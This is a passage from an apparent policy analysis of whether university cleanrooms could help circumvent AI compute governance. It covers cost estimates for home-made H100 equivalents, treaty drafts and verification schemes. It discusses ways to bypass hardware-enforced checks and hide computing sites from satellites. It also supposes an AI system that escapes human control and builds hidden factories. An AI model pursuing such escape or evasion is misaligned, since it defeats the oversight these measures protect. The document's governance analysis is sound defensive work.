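Teaching can also lead to prosecution. J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, received a four-year sentence in 2009 for exporting technical data from a US Air Force drone project, partly by giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to it. He was charged under the weapons rules, not the EAR, but the principle resembles that of a deemed export. All three cases involved transfers abroad or to foreigners, and none of the penalties was for making something in the United States.

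### How Britain screens researchers

Britain relies more on vetting researchers in advance. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many foreign nationals need a certificate before starting postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including parts of electronic engineering and materials science. The Foreign Office reviews the applicant and the proposed work for any risk that the knowledge will contribute to weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

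ATAS has no equivalent of the fundamental research exclusion. A Chinese student who plans to publish everything still needs a certificate if the subject is on the list, whereas an American university could often teach the same student without a licence. British officials also review a description of the research before the student enters a cleanroom, so they might learn of a foreign researcher's plan to build an unusual processor earlier than anyone in the American system would.

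But the official would assess the danger of the knowledge to Britain's security, not whether the processor would contain a safety check. ATAS also does not apply to British citizens, so a British student who made the same processor would not need a certificate. Like the American rules, ATAS would not cover a chip that a citizen made and used in their own country, so any control on it would have to come from another law.

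## Whether these chips could defeat a rule enforced in hardware

Export rules would not stop someone from making a processor for use in the same country. A new law could, but enforcing it in shared facilities would be worthwhile only if chips made there could cause the harm the law was meant to prevent, which depends on what the chips are used for. Training or running an advanced AI system takes enormous computing power, but controlling a drone or a laboratory machine takes very little, and the best university-made processors may already be complex enough for some of these tasks.

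### Matching one AI accelerator

Suppose a shared facility had a complete 350 nm process as good as Intel's in 1997. Several universities have steppers that can print lines that fine, but the assumption is still generous, since RV16X-NANO, the largest of the university-made processors described earlier, has only 14,702 transistors. Intel's first Pentium II, a 350 nm chip, had 7.5 million transistors on a die of about 203 mm², while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. At the Pentium II's density, 80 billion transistors would cover about 2.2 m² of silicon, or roughly 120 wafers 150 mm across, even if every die worked.

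These wafers would still do less work than an H100, because the older transistors switch more slowly. The Pentium II ran at up to 300 MHz, while the H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz. Matching the H100 would therefore take about six times as much silicon, or 64,000 dies on more than 700 wafers. The clustered-fault formula used earlier gives a yield of about 25% for a die of this size, assuming a defect density of 1 fault per cm². That raises the total to about 3,000 wafers, not counting the space lost to incomplete dies at the edge of each one.

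The fees would come to about $6.6 million at the $2,200 per wafer estimated earlier for a company using UCSB Nanofab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. The home-made equivalent of one H100 would cost about 200 times as much, before wages, masks and process development.

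It would also use far more electricity. The fastest of the first Pentium IIs drew about 43 watts, so 64,000 similar chips would draw nearly 3 megawatts (MW), compared with up to 700 watts for an H100.

Memory is another obstacle. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. Building that much from ordinary six-transistor cells would take nearly 4 trillion transistors, almost 50 times as many as are in the processor itself. The maker could buy standard memory chips instead, but would have to connect them to 64,000 processors that constantly exchange data. Moving data between chips takes more time and energy than moving it within one, so the machine would probably be much slower than its transistor count suggests.

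The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, though. AI systems spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, and much of an H100 does other things. A chip built only for this multiplication might need just a tenth of the silicon. The table shows both cases, using the earlier upper estimate of 4,700 wafers a year for an average American site that gave up all its other work. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, or 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

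| Computing power | Wafers, if design is like the H100 | Years of output | Wafers, if design needs a tenth of the silicon | Years of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100-equivalent | 3,000 | 0.6 | 300 | 0.06 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 48,000 | 10 | 4,800 | 1 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 30 million | 6,400 | 3 million | 640 |

Companies train the most advanced AI systems on tens of thousands of accelerators or more, so the last row applies to frontier AI. Errors in the assumed yield or design could change the result tenfold in either direction, but a shared facility would still need at least decades.

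The row for 16 H100-equivalents matters because Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would allow groups of chips up to that size to operate without monitoring. They calculated that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring of training runs would begin. The same chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, above which the treaty would ban training. A single H100-equivalent would need about four months to reach the first level and 32 years to reach the second. A facility could therefore spend most of a year making 3,000 wafers and then need another four months for a training run just large enough to report.

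### Running a model, and easier sources of chips

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, performs about 16 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word). RV16X-NANO would take more than 18 days per token at its tested speed, even if it completed one operation per clock cycle and had enough memory attached. A good laptop can produce several tokens per second.

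A 350 nm chip designed to run AI models could be fast enough to use, but it would offer its maker little that a laptop does not already. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using the many AI models whose weights are already public. A rule on new chips would face the same difficulty, because people could run these models on ordinary computers they already own.

Staff-run research fabs could come closer to producing a useful amount of computing power. By the earlier upper estimate, the Albany complex could make 63,000 working chips a year like Nvidia's GT200 if it made nothing else. Scher and colleagues rate a chip by its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, which makes about 800 GT200s equal to one H100. A year's output would therefore equal about 80 H100s, five times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips. But a graphics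 card with a GT200 drew up to 236 watts, so running the whole set would take about 15 MW. A regime with such a low limit would have good reason to cover Albany, and the staff there already know what they are making.

People who want unsanctioned computing power also have easier sources than a cleanroom. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use this data in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An average shared facility would need more than 60,000 years to produce as much computing power as those million chips, even with the design that uses a tenth of the silicon.

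### The controller inside a machine

Tegmark and Omohundro would apply their provable contracts to AI processors and to other sensitive devices, such as DNA synthesis machines, military drones and the machines that make GPUs. Before a device did anything, its secure hardware would check a proof or a cryptographic signature (a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce). An adversary might try to replace that hardware with a controller that skips the check.

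The replacement would need far fewer transistors than an accelerator. A few thousand to tens of thousands may be enough for a simple machine, since the 6502, which had 3,500, ran a home computer. WUJI and RV16X-NANO are in this range, but they are too slow for many uses. For example, a drone has to adjust its motors hundreds of times a second, and WUJI cannot add two numbers that quickly. A silicon circuit with 100,000 transistors, which a determined team might be able to make in a shared facility, would probably be fast enough.

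Even perfect control of shared facilities would do almost nothing to keep simple controllers from an adversary, because far more complex microcontrollers, such as the RP2040, cost about a dollar. Companies sell microcontrollers in huge numbers for toys, cars and household appliances, and the ones already in use would keep working if a government required proof checks on new ones.

A rule on machines therefore has to work even if the adversary has a suitable controller. One way is to build the check into several essential parts, so that a motor drive or a pump responds only to signed commands. A substitute controller would then fail without the secret key, however many transistors it had. The main problem becomes protecting the key. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and trigger zeroisation, which erases the keys. They also suggest fuses that disable the hardware,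 but warn that an attacker could trigger these to put a machine out of action.

Signed commands would protect some machines better than others. Anyone can buy an ordinary electric motor that turns when current flows through it, so a person who builds a drone from standard parts can avoid protected motors. A machine with many specialised parts is harder to build from scratch and gives its manufacturer more places to put a check.

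*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) divides the adversaries these protections face into three tiers, with nation states in the third. Against the first two tiers, a protection is good enough if circumventing it costs more than complying. A state can afford to attack its own chips, so the aim is for the attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The paper compares this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for signs of tampering.

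By this standard, shared facilities pose little threat to rules on AI accelerators, because making an accelerator there costs far more than buying one. The opposite is true for simple controllers, which cost so little that restricting their manufacture adds no useful barrier, so the device's own defences have to make circumvention expensive.

Shared facilities might matter more as places to examine or alter approved chips. The third tier in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* consists of states with access to specialised failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers open finished chips to see what is inside. Many shared facilities have similar equipment, such as electron microscopes, so a few people outside government may have some of these capabilities. But the work takes rare expertise and usually deals with one chip at a time. According to the paper, supply-chain compromise is a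 more serious threat from states, because a hidden flaw introduced at a foundry can affect a whole production run.

### An adversary who builds everything elsewhere

An adversary with enough time and money could build separate factories, computers and machines in a hidden place, where none of Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs would apply. The adversary might be a government or an AI system that had escaped human control and could direct robots. Protecting existing infrastructure would then be only a partial solution.

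Omohundro accepted much of this objection in online comments. He thought hidden AI systems could be a huge problem and that the risk would be highest during the transition to provable infrastructure, while older systems remained open to attack. He thought the transition might involve great hardship and loss of life.

In his main reply, Omohundro imagines a future in which provable infrastructure includes manufacturing and data centres, so that society can set absolute limits on total computing power and nobody could build outside the system. But this answers the objection only if somebody has already brought every manufacturer into the system, and Omohundro himself said that everything depends on how the world gets there from its present state.

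Omohundro also suggested looking for hidden systems with networks of sensors, which could carry proofs that they reveal nothing unless they detect a situation that all parties have agreed on in advance. Rival countries might accept such sensors where they would refuse human inspectors. He admitted that he did not yet understand how this would work in practice. It is still the better of the two replies, because it deals with the period when some systems remain outside the rule.

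However, the sensors would need something distinctive to detect. A large data centre gives off a lot of heat, but an etcher in a cleanroom uses the same gases and about the same power whether it is making a laser or a processor. A sensor on the machine could count wafers and hours, but someone would have to examine a circuit's pattern to tell that it was unusual.

A shared facility would be a poor place for a hostile AI system to start a hidden chip industry. The staff, other users and suppliers of gases and masks could notice, and the output would be tiny. An AI system might help a small team develop a process with fewer failed batches, which could raise the complexity of the circuits well above the academic record. But one stepper and one etcher still could not process as many wafers as a factory does. A serious adversary would need its own factory, and the treaty proposals concentrate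 on that possibility.

### What falling thresholds would change

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: inspectors must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure that new chips enter the monitoring system, and find hidden existing chips. Only the second task involves chip-making. They consider it feasible today because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

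They argue that covert fabs cannot currently make frontier AI chips, because a fab capable of making them would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for several years. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that a dangerous AI system needs, so a treaty would have to lower its limits over time. Eventually, weaker chips from smaller plants would be enough to violate the treaty, and covert fabs would become feasible.

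Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden computing sites to become a problem before hidden fabs do, because a fab is larger and easier to find than the computing site it would supply. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect a site of about 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

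The estimate for satellites depends on a single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that analysis, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The smallest appears to have been a university's computing cluster.

These estimates assume modern chips. A site using 350 nm chips as inefficient as Pentium IIs would reach 10 MW at about four H100-equivalents, and one using GT200s would reach it at about 50. A design that needed only a tenth of the silicon might save most of that power, but a site using old technology would still be much easier to find than a modern one with the same computing power. Falling thresholds therefore help people who make their own chips less than they help people who hide modern ones.

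Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss research facilities in their analysis of chip production, and their argument about covert fabs does not fully apply to them, because inspectors can find a shared facility's address and tool list online. Those details do not show what the facility's users are making, however.

The remedies would also affect shared facilities differently from commercial fabs. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would halt production at any fab whose output inspectors could not track, which would give a commercial fab a strong incentive to cooperate. If the regime counted every shared facility as a fab, it could stop thousands of unrelated experiments because nobody had a system for tracking student wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest tracking chip-making machines as limits fall, which would be less disruptive because a machine can stay in use while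 inspectors track its location.

### How the proposed rules would apply to research

Most proposals focus on chips after they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included some form of production tracking, but only three included inspections of fabs.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several controls on manufacturing. Governments would watch for the construction of new advanced fabs, restrict access to equipment and materials, and inspect plants to check that they make only authorised designs or stay within a production limit. They could also shut plants down and use satellite images or electricity records to confirm the closures. Most of these measures assume a large plant with a stable product. A production limit makes sense for a factory that makes one chip by the million, but it is hard to define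 for a cleanroom where one user makes lasers and the next makes pressure sensors.

The paper gives silicon wafers as an example of a material to restrict. Every shared facility that works with silicon uses them, so restricting all wafers would affect nearly all of these facilities' users. A rule limited to 300 mm wafers would spare most of them, because university tools usually take smaller wafers. It would still cover Albany, imec and the factories that make advanced chips.

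Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed rules. Article VI of their draft would track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. It covers plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips" and would stop production wherever inspectors could not track it. The article does not mention research facilities.

The draft defines an advanced chip as one made at the 28 nm node or better and treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. University processes at 350 nm or coarser would therefore fall outside Article VI. So would Albany's 65 nm designs, although Albany's research at finer nodes might bring the site under the article.

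Under this definition, the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could be read literally as excluding any number of 65 nm accelerators, because it also applies only to groups of "AI chips". Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they write in their commentary that chips suitable for AI need monitoring whenever their combined computing power exceeds the limit. The ban on large training runs would still apply, since it does not depend on the type of chip. The treaty's technical body could also propose a better definition.

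A node is also an awkward measure for university work, because a laboratory that makes a few transistors with 18 nm gates has no complete process to label. The treaty would need another measure for these laboratories, perhaps the number of transistors in a finished circuit or the number of operations the circuit can perform per second.

The draft's rules on equipment could affect universities more than its rules on chips. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes lithography, deposition, etching, measurement and testing machines used to make AI chips. Any transfer of such equipment, even within a country, would need the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. If officials interpreted the definition broadly, a university might need both governments' agreement to sell an old etcher to another university in the same city. If they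 included only machines capable of advanced production, the sale would need no permission. Scher and colleagues left the complete list to an annex, so the effect on universities would depend largely on what its writers included.

The draft treaty would also restrict research that could undermine its verification methods. Research into a cheap way to make powerful chips in a small laboratory might qualify, because the treaty relies on a concentrated supply chain. The restriction would apply to a topic, so it could affect a theorist without cleanroom access as much as an engineer with an etcher.

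In the University of Oxford study *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) address the separate problem of verifying that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. They found that no single technique gives enough protection, and they recommend several layers of checks carried out by neutral organisations, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. The abstract does not mention research facilities.

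The proposal to match the level of assurance to a chip's importance would suit shared facilities well. A student's ring oscillator would need no verification, while an accelerator for a large data centre would need a great deal. But it works only for chips that somebody has declared, and a regime would still need a way to decide which university projects need higher levels of assurance.

### Possible rules and their cost to open research

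The cheapest measure would be a register in which each facility declares its lithography tools, its wafer size, the most advanced complete process it can run and roughly how many wafers it can finish. American sites that receive NSF's new funding will have to publish their tools and prices anyway, so registering would add little work for them. The register would show which few sites had a process stable enough for complex circuits. It would not show what anyone had made, and private laboratories would appear only if the law required them to register.

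Updating the register when a site's capabilities change would make it much more useful. A new stepper would matter less than a complete CMOS process with a design kit. A facility with such a process would start to resemble IHP or Albany, and regulators could reasonably give it some of a foundry's duties. Other shared facilities could carry on as before.

Project review would tell regulators more but would be more burdensome. A facility might ask users to declare any digital circuit above a certain complexity and how many copies they plan to make. A limit based on transistor count is easy to apply, but it would also cover harmless repetitive circuits, such as the gas sensor with two million nanotube transistors. A limit based on computing speed would be more accurate. Even a limit of one ten-thousandth of an H100's speed would be about 80,000 times the estimated top speed of RV16X-NANO, so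 hardly any current research would reach it. The limit should apply to the combined speed of all of a project's chips, since someone could otherwise divide a large machine into many small ones.

The burden of project review depends mainly on how many users must do more than declare that they are not making a processor, which most could do in a minute. Users whose projects exceed the limit would have to reveal part of their design, which could conflict with confidentiality agreements or discourage companies from using the facility. Detailed reviews would also take staff away from training and repairs, and a long government review could delay a doctoral student by a semester.

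Users could make false declarations, so facilities would need a way to check them. They could compare a small random sample with mask files and machine logs, which would take much less work than examining every design. An inspector could visit if the records suggested a long, undeclared production run. Routine inspections would be harder to justify because they would expose many users' unpublished work to look for a chip that, on the figures above, would be a very expensive way to get very little computing power.

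The most intrusive option would be to put Tegmark and Omohundro's checks on every stepper and etcher. Many university steppers date from the 1990s, and the new controls would have to work on them without affecting their accuracy. Each check would also have to rely on one pattern or one etching recipe, which often isn't enough to determine whether the final circuit is acceptable. Researchers change their recipes constantly and would need new permission each time.

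The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for a lighter approach. Scher and colleagues cite it because it requires countries to declare their weapons production plants and open them to inspection. It also exempts very small laboratories, a parallel they do not draw in their articles on AI chips. Using any amount of the most tightly controlled chemicals, which include nerve agents, as a weapon is illegal. But a laboratory may make less than 100 grams of them a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it or accepting routine inspections. Laboratories that make more for these purposes need government approval, must declare their work, and may make no more than 10 kg a year.

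A treaty on AI chips could make a similar distinction by giving each research facility an annual allowance of computing power. The case for an exemption is arguably stronger than in chemistry, since 100 grams of nerve agent could kill many people, while a year's output of university-made processors could not train a useful language model. The allowance could be generous at first, and the treaty's technical body could reduce it if algorithms improved or university fabrication processes became much better.

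Chips differ from chemicals in that people can connect chips from many laboratories, or from several years of work, into one machine. A limit for each facility would therefore have to be low enough that the combined output of a few dozen sites stayed harmless. If each site could make the equivalent of one-hundredth of an H100 per year, a hundred sites would need 16 years to accumulate the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Each site's yearly allowance would still be about 8 million times the estimated top speed of RV16X-NANO.
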